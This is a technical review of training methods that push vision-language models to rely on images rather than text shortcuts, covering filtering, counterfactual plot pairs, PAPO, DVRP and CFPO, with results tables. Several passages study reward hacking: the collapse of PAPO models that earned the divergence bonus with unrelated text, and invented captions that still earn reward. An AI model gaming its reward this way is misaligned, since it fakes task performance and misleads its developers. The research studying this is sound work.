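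Ye and colleagues trained 3B models on a filtered set of 1,288 Geometry3K questions and on an unfiltered set. After 100 steps, the models had similar accuracy on the test questions and similar pair accuracy on named points, whichever set they were trained on. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter, because the runs also differed in their reward and in whether the vision encoder could change. It is also unclear whether the filter was meant to remove text-only shortcuts.

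Heakl and colleagues' method raised a 2B model's average score on ten benchmarks from 59.2% to 62.4%, while the best competing method raised it by 1.0 point. However, the methods also differ in how they produce questions and answers. Human raters judged 94% of the new method's answers correct, compared with 76% of those that earlier methods chose by majority vote. Better answers could explain much of the advantage, so the comparison doesn't show how much the blind filter contributed.

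*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses four versions of a question set that differ in phrasing, and trains Qwen3.5-4B separately on each with the same number of images (440). Accuracy on the version whose wording depends on the image rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. But the study tested each trained model on held-out questions with the same phrasing as its training set, so this gain doesn't show whether the wording made the model rely more on images in general. The study also rephrases questions instead of filtering them.

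The closest controlled evidence comes from an experiment that adds shortcuts instead of removing them. Ye and colleagues trained 7B models on questions about plots, and in a second set of runs they also put a caption of each plot in the prompt. The images, reward and number of steps were the same in both sets. By the end of training, both groups of models answered at least 97% of their training questions correctly. On new plots without captions, accuracy rose by 32.3 points after training without captions and by 12.0 points after training with them. The difference was 20.3 points, with a 95% interval from 16.3 to 24.3 over three pairs of runs.

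Pair accuracy on named points also rose less, by 4.3 points compared with an average of 13.9. Every model scored zero when grey canvases replaced the new plots. A blind test would therefore have shown the two groups to be equally dependent on images, even though one had improved much more at reading them.

This result supports the idea behind filtering, that text which gives away the answers can reduce what a model learns from images, but it doesn't show how much a filter would help on an ordinary dataset. The captions accompanied every question and often contained the answer, whereas text clues in a dataset such as ViRL39K are less regular. A filter also removes whole questions from the training set, not just their captions.

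### What filtering costs

GPT-5-mini's selection left out about 30,000 of the 38,000 physics problems and 17,000 questions from ViRL39K. Training for the same number of updates then repeats the remaining questions more often. With 256 questions per update, as in the Qwen3-VL-4B runs of Xiang and colleagues, 200 updates would cover the full physics set 1.3 times and the selected 8,000 problems 6.4 times. Repetition gives a model more chances to memorize answers, so a filter meant to remove one text-only shortcut could encourage another.

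The questions a filter removes may be useful for training, because reasoning learned from text can transfer to questions with images. Removing them could therefore lower accuracy on questions with images, even if it makes a larger share of the reward depend on the image.

The choice of filtering model also affects which questions are removed. Ye and colleagues' sample includes 2,789 free-form ViRL39K questions. Removing those that Gemma-3 answered correctly without the image would eliminate about 870, while using InternVL3-9B as the filter would eliminate about 363. The two filtered sets would therefore differ by at least about 500 questions.

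A filtering model stronger than the model in training may remove questions that the latter could answer only by using the image, while a weaker one leaves shortcuts that the model in training can find. Filtering with the model in training avoids this mismatch at the start. Heakl and colleagues nearly do this by filtering with a copy of the model. But the model can learn new shortcuts during training, as the one trained on PMC-VQA seems to have done. Repeating the filter during training would catch some of these, but it would require sampling more answers without the image.

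A filter meant to remove text-solvable questions may mostly remove easy ones. If a model answers a question correctly in 15 of 16 attempts without the image, it will usually be right nearly every time with the image. Such a question rarely produces a mixed group, so removing it leaves more room in each batch for questions that do. Accuracy could then improve because more of the batch produced a training signal, even if the model learned nothing more from the images.

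Conversely, a difficulty filter can wrongly drop a question that has complete visual necessity. If a model answers correctly in all 16 attempts with the image and in none without it, the filter would remove the question as too easy.

To separate the two effects, a developer could compare the filtered set with a set of the same size that keeps the text-solvable questions and is equally hard when the images are shown. Ye and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they compared ViRL39K with their own questions. They grouped questions by success rate with the image and gave each group the same weight in both datasets. The average Δq then fell from 0.126 to 0.094 for ViRL39K and barely changed for their own questions, from 0.249 to 0.251. The difference between the datasets therefore did not come from one having easier questions.

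## Training on questions built so that the image is necessary

A filter can only choose among existing questions, few of which were written to teach a model to read images. Ye and colleagues instead used a program to draw plots and produce new questions and answers, so they could decide which fact in the picture determines the answer and how much the text helps.

Their design rule, "visual resolvability", requires that a correct answer depend on visual evidence and that the model be able to learn the task. The stated version of the triangle problem fails the first condition, and a question about a label too blurred to read fails the second.

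For 92.9% of the questions in the researchers' sampling test before training, the image raised the 7B model's success rate and the model gave both right and wrong answers with the image.

### One plot, three kinds of question

Each plot shows 8, 12 or 20 labelled points. In one eight-point plot, the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1). The question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate, so the answer is −1. The program then makes a counterfactual twin by moving K8 to (6, −1) and leaving the other points in place. K8 is still the lowest point, so the answer is now 6. The question is the same for both plots, so a model that relies on the wording alone can't get both right.

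The researchers can ask for the same coordinate with three levels of cue.

| Cue | What the prompt gives | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Marked point ("cued readout") | The name K8 and an arrow pointing to it | Read the x-coordinate |
| Named point ("find-and-bind") | The name K8 | Find K8 and read its x-coordinate |
| Relation only ("discovery") | The fact that the point has the smallest y-coordinate | Work out which point is meant and read its x-coordinate |

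A separate identification question asks which labelled point has the smallest y-coordinate. The answer is K8 for both plots.

In a third of the pairs, the target point moves, as K8 does. In another third, a different point becomes the target. In the rest, the image changes but the answer does not, so a model that changes its answer whenever the image changes will also lose reward.

The training set used 720 of these scenes, each with 8 or 12 points. Each scene has two plots, and each plot had one relation question and one identification question, for a total of 2,880 prompts. The researchers kept the 20-point plots for testing and did not train on questions about marked or named points.

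Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with standard GRPO. Correctness and format counted equally in the reward, and the vision encoder and connecting network stayed frozen. The two plots in a pair were separate prompts with separate groups of rollouts, so there was no extra reward for solving both. Each step used 240 prompts, and a full pass through the data took 12 steps.

### Results on denser plots

The table shows accuracy on new 20-point plots, always with the real plot at test time. Each figure comes from 200 questions.

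| Question | Untrained | Grey canvases, 30 steps | Real plots, 30 steps | Real plots, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked point | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Named point | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Relation only | 42.5% | 38.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| Identification | 82.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

Accuracy on relation questions rose by 45 percentage points over 100 steps, with a 95% interval from 36.5 to 54. Three more runs with new random seeds reached 73.0% to 76.0% after 30 steps, and the one that continued to step 100 reached 89.5%. By comparison, the 7B model's accuracy on a similar set of 20-point plots barely changed after 100 steps on Geometry3K with real diagrams, going from 47.0% to 46.0%.

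These scores count each question separately, and half of the questions come from pairs whose answer stays the same. A stricter count uses only the 50 pairs in which the target moves. The untrained model solved both questions in 14 of these pairs, and the trained model solved both in 29 pairs after 30 steps and 40 after 100.

Ye and colleagues also set conditions for a valid test before they generated these plots. For example, a caption had to be a poor substitute for the plot, and simple classifiers had to be unable to tell the two plots in a pair apart. Only the 20-point plots met every condition. At 8 and 12 points, too many questions could be answered from the captions alone, though accuracy on those plots rose as well, from 58.5% to 99.0% at 8 points and from 56.0% to 94.0% at 12.

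After training, the model did better on named points than on marked ones, although the marked ones differ only by an added arrow. Such arrows never appeared in training and may have distracted the model.

The model improved both at working out which point a question meant and at reading the coordinates. Before training, it could not identify the target point in 35 of the 200 questions. It gave the right coordinate for 5 of those 35 before training and for 22 after 30 training steps. On the other 165 questions, correct answers rose from 80 to 126.

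The model can also combine these skills after practising them separately. In another set of runs, the researchers kept the identification questions but replaced the relation questions with questions about named points. After 30 steps, these models scored 69.5% to 72.0% on relation questions, which they had never trained on. Their average was 4.2 points lower than that of the models trained on relation questions, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

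The training reward passed 0.97 by step 13, just after the first pass through the data, but accuracy on separate 12- and 20-point plots kept rising until step 75. Stopping when the reward levelled off would have missed much of this improvement. But the researchers restarted training at steps 30, 50 and 75, and each restart replaced the reference copy used in the drift penalty. This let the model move further from its starting point and may have contributed to the later gains.

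### Grey canvases at test and in training

When grey canvases replaced the test plots, the models trained with real plots answered none of the 200 relation questions correctly. Their correct answers therefore depended on having the plot. The untrained model also scored zero, so this test doesn't show that training created the dependence.

The score of zero also slightly understates how well guessing can do, because when given a grey canvas these models still gave the untrained model's default answer of 0, which is never correct. On another set of 1,332 questions with the images removed, every model got 7–8% right, about what choosing at random among the 14 possible answers would give.

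Blind training with grey canvases tests whether the model learned from the plots. Over four seeds, accuracy on relation questions fell by an average of 3.3 points after blind training and rose by 32.1 after training with real plots, a difference of 35.4 points (interval 32.3 to 38.4). Practice with the answer format and exposure to the wording can't explain the improvement, because the blind-trained models had both.

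By contrast, blind training on Geometry3K had produced between half and four fifths of the normal gain. The blind runs on plots ended at step 30, so there is no blind run to compare with the further rise from 74.0% to 87.5%.

The blind-trained models almost never answered correctly during training, so this control removed nearly all the reward for correctness as well as the image. Perhaps any training that rewarded plenty of correct answers would have improved their use of plots.

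### The same reward with a caption in the prompt

The caption experiment described earlier addresses that possibility, because its models received the real plots and were often rewarded. At the first training step, 52–57% of answers were correct with captions and 29–34% without them. On new 20-point plots without captions, the accuracy of the models trained with captions rose by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 for the models trained on plots alone. Earning reward with the image in the prompt was therefore not enough to produce the full gain.

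Even when Ye and colleagues added captions to the test, the captioned models scored only 61.0% to 65.5%, below every model trained on plots alone and tested without captions. The lack of a caption they had come to expect therefore does not fully explain their poor results. The researchers conclude that the captioned models learned to read the caption. These models must have learned something about plots too, since the interval for their 12-point gain excludes zero and many captions lacked the answer.

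Captions also make the questions easier. If this made groups of rollouts unanimous sooner, the captioned models had fewer chances to learn, which could explain part of the difference.

### Mixing built questions with ordinary ones

The researchers next mixed the built questions with questions from ViRL39K. They trained the 7B model for 30 steps on each mixture, keeping the total number of prompts the same. The table shows accuracy on relation questions about another set of 20-point plots, pair accuracy on the earlier test of named points, and accuracy on 4,239 held-out ViRL39K questions.

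| Share of built questions | Relation questions, 20 points | Named-point pairs | ViRL39K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0% | 76.8% | 50.9% |
| None | 46.0% | 79.7% | 54.8% |
| One third | 74.5% | 90.8% | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | 74.0% | 92.7% | 52.2% |
| All | 80.0% | 93.0% | 41.9% |

When built questions made up one third of the training mixture, the model gained 27.5 points on relation questions, more than 80% of the 33-point gain from training on built questions alone. Each row is a single run, so small differences between the mixtures mean little.

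The ordinary questions may even have helped. After 30 steps, the model in the one-third mixture run had trained on 2,400 built prompts, and its accuracy was 74.5%. The run with only built questions reached that number of prompts at step 10, when its accuracy was 67.5%. But the mixed run had made three times as many updates, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the ordinary questions and how much from longer training.

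Training only on built questions lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 41.9% on ViRL39K, from 68.2% to 53.2% on MathVista, and from 53.6% to 45.7% on BLINK. On ViRL39K, the whole loss came from multiple-choice questions, where accuracy dropped from 64.0% to 32.5%. The reported totals imply that accuracy on the remaining questions stayed at about 46%. The built questions ask for a number or a point's label, never an option letter, so the model may have become worse at answering with option letters rather than at solving the problems. Ye and colleagues don't test this explanation.

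The model trained on the one-third mixture avoided the loss and scored slightly above the untrained model on all three tests, although training on ordinary questions alone gave a ViRL39K score 2.9 points higher. Blind retention on MathVista and BLINK, corrected for chance, barely changed from before training. The mixture taught the model to read plots, but there is no sign that it made the model depend more on images in these benchmarks.

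### How far the skill carries

Accuracy also improved on plots that the researchers had built before the training set existed. After 100 steps of training on built questions alone, pair accuracy on named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on this original test and from 72.8% to 93.7% on a newly generated version. At step 30, training with real plots had added 16.2 percentage points on the original test, compared with about 0.2 in a matched run of blind training.

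Transfer was much weaker when the format changed. On older plots drawn in a different style, with the target point marked, pair accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 70.7%, though there was plenty of room for improvement. On tables, the untrained model already solved 99.3% of the pairs, so that test gives little evidence for or against transfer.

A test with a new relation, the nearest point, gave mixed results. The number of pairs solved rose from 19 to 33 out of 80 with 5 points per plot, but only from 22 to 28 with 20 points. This test had no blind-trained control.

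Building questions around images doesn't guarantee that training on them will improve a particular skill. Training on a second constructed set, of 3,000 pairs, improved the reading of marked points by 15 to 23 percentage points in four configurations, but it didn't improve the finding of named points in any of them.

The evidence is again limited to Qwen models. A 3B model also improved on 20-point relation questions, from 24.5% to 54.5% in 30 steps, but this test had no blind-trained control. The plots are synthetic, and their labels and coordinates are much easier to define than the content of a photograph or a scan. Ye and colleagues name natural images as the next test and say that researchers must first measure whether the questions need the images.

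The main experiments also did not include a run on unpaired plots. They show that training on questions that require the plot is useful, but not whether the counterfactual twins taught the model more than the same number of unrelated plots would have.

### Other training on paired or altered images

Other projects also train models on tasks that require the image. Ye and colleagues identify two as the closest precedents. *ViCrit* (2025) rewards a model for finding an error inserted into an image's caption, and *Visual Jigsaw* (2026) rewards it for putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order. According to Ye and colleagues, both report gains on benchmarks, but neither has a matched blind-training control.

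*Same or Not?* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model on 560,000 examples in which it sees two images and decides whether they show the same object. Only the images provide information about a particular pair, but they may allow a visual shortcut. Some non-matching pairs consist of a real photograph of an object and a generated version with incorrect details. A model could learn to answer "no" whenever it recognizes a generated image, without comparing the objects. Training without the images wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because the model needs to see them to use it.

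In *DeFacto* (2025), the altered image lacks the evidence needed to answer, and the correct response becomes "Unknown". To give that response, the model has to notice that evidence is missing, rather than read new evidence as it does with the K8 twin. Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed best overall when GRPO included a reward for these altered images. None of the experiment's four training settings hides all the training images.

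A reward can also depend on two responses. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) trains models on spatial reasoning by scoring a response to one input together with a response to an altered version of that input. It then converts the score into a reward for each response. A similar rule could reward a model only when it solves both K8 plots.

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to use counterfactual pairs of natural photographs. A vision-language model chose a wrong answer option that a small edit to the photograph could make true, and an image editor made the edit. A model then checked that the answer had changed and the rest of the scene had not. Of 5,079 candidate pairs, 2,959 remained, and the researchers used 2,365 for training and 594 for testing.

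Sun and colleagues' own method is distillation rather than reinforcement learning. A teacher model assigns probabilities to each token as the student writes a response, and the student learns to match them. The student also learns to match how the teacher's probabilities change between the original and edited photographs. As a baseline, Sun and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO on the dataset's training split.

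| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Average on seven benchmarks | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 47.6% |
| GRPO | 78.2% | 48.1% |
| Distillation, original photographs | 79.8% | 60.6% |
| Distillation, both photographs | 79.4% | 59.1% |
| Distillation, both photographs and the change between them | 81.0% | 65.8% |

GRPO barely changed a 4B model's pair accuracy, and a 0.8B model's stayed at 37.7%. This looks much less promising than the results on coordinate plots, but the training was also much shorter. Sun and colleagues describe one pass through the 2,365 pairs, while the coordinate runs used 7,200 prompts in their first 30 steps. The questions were also multiple choice, so lucky guesses could earn reward. The baseline is evidence about counterfactual training only if GRPO received both photographs in each pair, not just the originals.

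The distillation results raise doubts about how much pairing contributes by itself. Most of the gain in pair accuracy came from distillation on the original photographs, using a teacher that was given a hint about the answer. Adding the edited photographs as further examples did not help. Pair accuracy rose further only when the objective compared how the teacher and student responded to the edit.

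Edited photographs are also harder to control than generated plots. The untrained 4B model answered 62.0% of the questions correctly on the original photographs and 79.5% on the edited ones. The edits may have made the relevant object clearer, since the instructions required an unambiguous change. They may also have left traces that draw attention to the object.

The main comparisons by Sun and colleagues include no blind-training control. Sun and colleagues suggest extending their comparison of paired images to reinforcement learning.

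## Changing the training objective so that the answer depends on the image

Sun and colleagues' distillation objective compares how a model's output changes between two versions of a photograph. Several reinforcement learning methods make a similar comparison without a counterfactual pair. They hide or damage part of each training image, measure how much the model's output changes, and add that measurement to the quantity that training maximizes. The questions and the correctness reward stay the same.

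Suppose a rollout for the drawn version of the triangle problem contains the line "AC = 6" and ends in the correct answer, 10. A program can test whether the 6 came from the diagram by blacking out the leg lengths and recalculating the line's probability. If the probability hardly changes, the line probably came from a language prior. GRPO reinforces the line either way. The changed objectives add a bonus for the difference between the two probabilities, so a model scores higher if its output depends on the visual evidence.

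### PAPO and the masked image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced PAPO, the usual point of comparison for later work. PAPO divides each training image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blacks out each square with a probability of 60%. Qwen2.5-VL joins four squares of this size into one image token. If PAPO's squares line up with the model's, about 13% of the image tokens are completely black and fewer than 3% are untouched.

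The model writes its rollouts with the full image, as in ordinary GRPO. An extra pass through the model then calculates how probable the same rollouts would have been with the masked image. For a response o to a question q about an image I, PAPO uses the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})}$$

where π_θ is the model in training. The full objective is

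$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}\right) - \eta_1 H(\pi_\theta) - \eta_2 H(\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the model makes the same predictions with both images, and it has no upper limit. GRPO already uses a KL divergence to discourage drift from the reference copy, but PAPO adds this one as a bonus. The coefficient γ, usually 0.01 or 0.02, sets the weight of the bonus. H is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The two optional entropy terms keep training stable.

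Wang and colleagues estimate the divergence as r − log r − 1. If the "6" in "AC = 6" has a probability of 0.9 with the full diagram and 0.3 with the masked one, r is 0.9/0.3 = 3 and the estimate is 0.90. If the probabilities are equal, r is 1 and the estimate is zero.

The printed formula uses r where the usual estimator for responses sampled with the full image uses 1/r. The difference is large for tokens that depend heavily on the image. When r is 100, the printed formula gives 94.4 and the usual one gives 3.6. If the training code follows the printed formula, a few such tokens can dominate the bonus.

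The bonus does not depend on whether the answer is correct. It applies to every rollout, including those in unanimous groups, where GRPO's comparison provides no training signal. It also applies to the stated version of the triangle problem, which a model can solve without the diagram.

Random masks worked better than masks aimed at the most prominent objects, and the amount of the image hidden also mattered. For the 3B model, masking 80% of the squares gave an average score of 48.9% and masking the whole image gave 48.5%, both above GRPO's 47.9% but below the result for 60%. Wang and colleagues explain that a completely black image encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content. The model can then make its two outputs differ just by detecting whether a picture is present.

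### What PAPO gained

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen models on ViRL39K for two epochs, with and without the new terms. The table shows average accuracy (%) over nine scores from eight benchmarks, because the vision-centred part of MathVerse counts as a separate score.

| Model | Base algorithm | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 | 2.00 |
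| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 | 2.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.84 | 49.30 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 | 8.15 |

PAPO's largest gain is over a 7B DAPO run that collapsed late in training. Adding only an entropy term to DAPO raised its average to 62.27%, so the rest of PAPO adds less than one point.

Most of the 7B model's gain over GRPO comes from one test, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The average gain on the other eight scores was only 1.3 points. Better counting is a real visual improvement, but it is weak evidence that the model reads diagrams or charts better.

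Another comparison removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Without this penalty, GRPO reached 61.30% at 7B and PAPO reached 61.47%. Removing the penalty therefore helped the 7B model almost as much as adding PAPO's new terms. At 3B, PAPO kept a clear lead, with 53.15% compared with GRPO's 50.18%.

Wang and colleagues emphasize that PAPO helps more on tests that depend on vision. For the 7B model, the average gain was 5.3 points on the four scores they put in this group and 1.0 on the other five. Without the counting test, the vision-dependent group's average gain falls to 1.7 points.

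They sorted the tests by inspecting the questions. They inspected ViRL39K and Geometry3K in the same way and found questions with low dependence on vision only in Geometry3K. In Ye and colleagues' blind tests, however, the untrained 7B model kept a larger share of its accuracy on ViRL39K than on Geometry3K, though partly by guessing.

The researchers also examined 200 wrong answers from a 3B model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. PAPO reduced these errors by 30.5%. This is more direct evidence than a benchmark average because it is based on what the model wrote about the image.

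In a follow-up, they took 60 questions that the GRPO model had misread and found that the PAPO model answered 41% of them correctly. Some of this improvement would occur even without a better model, because they chose questions on which one GRPO response had failed, and a second response from the same model would have been right on some of them. They don't report results for a second GRPO attempt.

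### Collapse when the bonus is too large

The 3B model's average score rose from 48.6% at γ = 0.005 to 49.3% at 0.01 and 49.9% at 0.02, then fell to 34.4% at 0.04. The 7B model was more sensitive and collapsed at 0.02 unless training included the entropy terms.

Wang and colleagues call this failure "KL_prcp Hacking", after their symbol for the new divergence. The collapsed 7B model often began with text relevant to the question and then wrote unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated its responses about 18% lower for relevance than those of a model trained with GRPO. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to earn the bonus by writing highly unpredictable text.

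Before the collapse, the model's entropy rose with both the full and the masked image, so the researchers penalized entropy for both. Penalizing it only for the masked image delayed the collapse. Three other remedies prevented it in the 7B model: a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference copy (60.4% average accuracy), an entropy penalty for the full image alone (61.1%), and entropy penalties for both images (61.7%).

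A model can collapse during training and still have a respectable average score. With the entropy penalties set too low, a 7B PAPO model collapsed late in training but averaged 59.4%, above GRPO's 58.8%. It scored 92.5% on counting, and without that test its average was 1.7 points below GRPO's.

### DVRP adds a noisy image

A model can earn PAPO's bonus by reacting to the black squares themselves. Gao and colleagues address this with a differential visual reasoning policy (DVRP), which uses three versions of each training image: the original, a masked one and one with random noise that should leave the content recognizable. In the triangle problem, the model should change its output when black squares hide the 6 and the 8, but not when the diagram is grainy and both numbers are still legible.

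The objective is

$$J_{\text{DVRP}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda_{\text{nec}} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{\text{ori}} \| \pi^{\text{mask}}\right) - \lambda_{\text{rob}} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{\text{ori}} \| \pi^{\text{noise}}\right) - \lambda_{\text{ent}}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[H(\pi^{\text{noise}}) + H(\pi^{\text{mask}})\right]$$

The objective adds the first divergence, which rewards the model for changing its output when the mask hides part of the image, and subtracts the second, which penalizes it for changing its output when noise is added. The last term penalizes entropy because the model could otherwise avoid the noise penalty by giving every token the same probability, which would make it useless. The weights are 0.01 for each divergence and 0.05 for entropy.

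The noisy image is a weighted mixture of the original and random values:

$$I_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{1-\beta}\; I + \sqrt{\beta}\;\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise and β sets its strength. During training, β falls along an S-shaped curve from its highest value to half of it at the midpoint and almost zero at the end. For mathematics, the masks hide about 60% of the image and the noise starts strong. For medical images, Gao and colleagues mask only 20% and use weaker noise, since heavy damage could erase a small lesion.

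They report the following averages, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The general column averages six scores, mostly from mathematics benchmarks, and the medical column averages scores on four datasets.

| Training | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 59.5 |
| GRPO | 62.0 | 70.4 |
| PAPO | 63.7 | 72.4 |
| GRPO with the noise term only | 63.0 | 73.0 |
| GRPO with the masking term only | 64.0 | 74.3 |
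| DVRP | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Both terms seem to help, and the masking term helps more. With that term alone, DVRP is nearly the same method as PAPO, and the two have similar general averages.

The comparison with the baselines is less certain than it looks. Gao and colleagues say they retrained the baselines under the same conditions, but all six general scores they report for PAPO at 7B equal those Wang and colleagues published, truncated to one decimal place. Four of the six GRPO scores also match after rounding. For DAPO, five of the six scores match those from the run that collapsed, which would explain why DAPO looked so weak in the blind experiments that Gao and colleagues used to motivate their method.

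If Gao and colleagues copied these scores, the methods differ in more than the new terms. They trained for three epochs without the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, while the published GRPO and PAPO runs lasted two epochs and included it. Removing that penalty raised the 7B GRPO model's average on five of these six scores by 1.5 points, nearly half the size of DVRP's 3.2-point lead over GRPO.

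Some of DVRP's advantage on the medical tests could come from patterns in the questions' wording, because the models were trained and tested on different questions from the same four datasets. The image-trained model in Zafar and colleagues' study seems to have learned such patterns from one of these datasets, PMC-VQA. Gao and colleagues ran blind tests on GRPO and DAPO models but not on DVRP, so their results can't rule out this explanation.

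### CFPO hides features inside the model

*CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that random black squares are too coarse because they may miss the detail that matters or break up the structure of the image. Its method, counterfactual policy optimization, changes the information that passes through the language model's attention layers and leaves the pixels unchanged.

In an attention layer, each token gives every earlier token a weight and then adds up their "value" vectors in proportion to those weights. CFPO looks at the weights that the question's tokens give to the image tokens and picks out the unusually high ones, which are more than two standard deviations above the mean. It then replaces the corresponding values with the average over all image tokens. If A is the matrix of weights, V the values, V̄ the average and M a mask that is 1 at the high weights and 0 elsewhere, the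 altered output is

$$Z_{\text{cf}} = \big(A \odot (1-M)\big)V + \big(A \odot M\big)\bar{V}$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In the triangle problem, if the word "AB" gives a high weight to the image token that contains the 6, it receives a blend of the whole diagram instead. As in PAPO, training adds a bonus for the KL divergence between the normal output and the altered one.

The procedure Yu and colleagues use doesn't blind the model, though they call the altered output a "blind prediction" that comes purely from language priors. Image features with lower weights remain. The mask also covers only what the question's tokens take from the image, so the procedure as described still lets the response's tokens use the original features directly.

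The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for the 3B model on ten benchmarks.

| Base algorithm | Alone | With PAPO | With CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.88 | 54.59 | 55.30 |
| DAPO | 55.60 | 57.24 | 58.49 |

CFPO leads PAPO by 0.7 points with GRPO and 1.3 with DAPO. Changing the threshold for a high weight from two standard deviations to one or three lowered CFPO's average to 54.6% and 54.4% respectively, about the same as PAPO's. The published error bars come from eight attempts at each question by the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. On Qwen3-VL-2B, CFPO leads PAPO by 6.6 points, but the PAPO and GRPO scores in that comparison come from the earlier paper.

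The same experiments include POPE, whose questions require the photograph, so accuracy on it should rise if these objectives improve the use of images. CFPO scored 0.8 points higher than GRPO and 0.1 higher than DAPO, while PAPO scored 0.6 points lower than GRPO and 2.0 lower than DAPO.

Yu and colleagues also present examples in which CFPO corrects the other models' mistakes. One question asks how many pieces of pizza would remain if someone ate half, and the expected answer is 2. The CFPO model answers 2, but it reasons both that one slice would remain from each half and that all the slices have been taken out. Because this reasoning contradicts itself, the example is poor evidence that the CFPO model read the photograph better than the others did.

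The entropy term is described in conflicting ways, which matters to anyone reproducing these methods. Wang and colleagues say theirs keeps entropy low. Yu and colleagues give the same formula for the full image but say it encourages exploration, which means keeping entropy high. CFPO is also slow, adding 54% to the time for each training step with GRPO. PAPO adds 19% at 3B and 42% at 7B.

### Correcting the output at test time

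Hint-GRPO (ICCV 2025) also aims to reduce reliance on text. During training, it gives the model hints on hard questions so that some rollouts succeed. However, it corrects for text bias at test time, when it adjusts the scores of the candidates for each token to give the image more influence.

Yu and colleagues mention another method that acts at the same step, visual contrastive decoding, which makes a second prediction from a noisy image and uses it to correct the first. Suppose a diagram shows a leg of length 5, but the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5 and "5" a probability of 0.4. With a very noisy copy of the diagram, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. The clear diagram therefore makes "5" four times as probable and "6" slightly less probable. Multiplying each original probability by this change would lead the model to choose 5.

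Such a correction can help a model use what it already extracts from the image. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, so any text-only shortcut that training reinforced remains when the model runs without the correction. Yu and colleagues point out that making two predictions for each token also doubles the computation.

### Rewarding a useful caption

Visionary-R1, another method from 2025, changes the reward instead of adding a divergence. The model has to describe the image before it reasons, and it earns extra reward if the description is enough to answer the question. For the drawn triangle problem, the description would have to include the leg lengths of 6 and 8, not just say that the shape is a right triangle.

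This makes the model write down what it claims to see, so a person can check it. But a caption can be sufficient to answer the question without being true. A model that guesses a 6-8-10 triangle from the wording can put the invented leg lengths in its caption, and anyone who reads the caption will calculate 10. If the guess is right, the caption also earns the extra reward. In the version of the problem whose text states both lengths, even an empty caption is sufficient.

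The reward also favours facts that are easy to put into words, and many details of a crowded plot are hard to describe. Wang and colleagues similarly object that separating description from reasoning can lose low-level visual details.

### Training on altered images for robustness

Some methods alter the training images for the opposite purpose, to make the model more reliable when the image changes in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. NoisyRollout (2025) adds rollouts that the model generates from moderately altered images, and *Vision Matters* (2025) trains on simple visual perturbations. Robustness alone doesn't require the model to depend on the image, since a model that ignores images is unaffected by changes to them. DVRP's noise term has the same weakness, which is why it needs the masking term as well.

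Yet robustness training with NoisyRollout raises benchmark scores about as much as PAPO does. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the 3B model averaged 47.9% with GRPO, 49.9% with PAPO, 50.6% with NoisyRollout, and 51.9% with PAPO and NoisyRollout combined. NoisyRollout's MathVerse score may be a copying error, because it is identical to its MathVista score. Using GRPO's MathVerse score instead would make NoisyRollout's average 49.9%, the same as PAPO's.

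Two methods with nearly opposite aims produced similar gains, so a higher score after PAPO isn't enough to show that the model depends more on images.

### What a large divergence leaves open

These objectives address a gap in GRPO, because the divergence bonus adds a reason to favour a correct rollout that depends on the diagram over a correct one that doesn't. The correctness reward still applies, so in a mixed group a misreading that leads to a wrong answer has a negative advantage.

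But the bonus measures only whether the output changes. Suppose the model misreads the 6 as a 9. If "9" has a probability of 0.9 with the full diagram and 0.3 with the masked one, the estimate is 0.90, the same as for the correct reading. In this respect, the bonus resembles the image sensitivity that Zafar and colleagues measured with random swaps, which can be high even when the right image doesn't improve accuracy.

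A model can also increase the divergence without reading the full image any better. The ratio r rises if the model makes "6" more probable with the diagram or less probable with the masked diagram. The model might do the latter by learning to write something else whenever it detects black squares. PAPO's collapse shows that, in practice, a model can earn the bonus while its answers get worse.

The bonus also gives little help where the model needs it most. For the estimate that PAPO and CFPO print, the direction of the update is

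$$\nabla\,(r - \log r - 1) = (r-1)\,\nabla \log r$$

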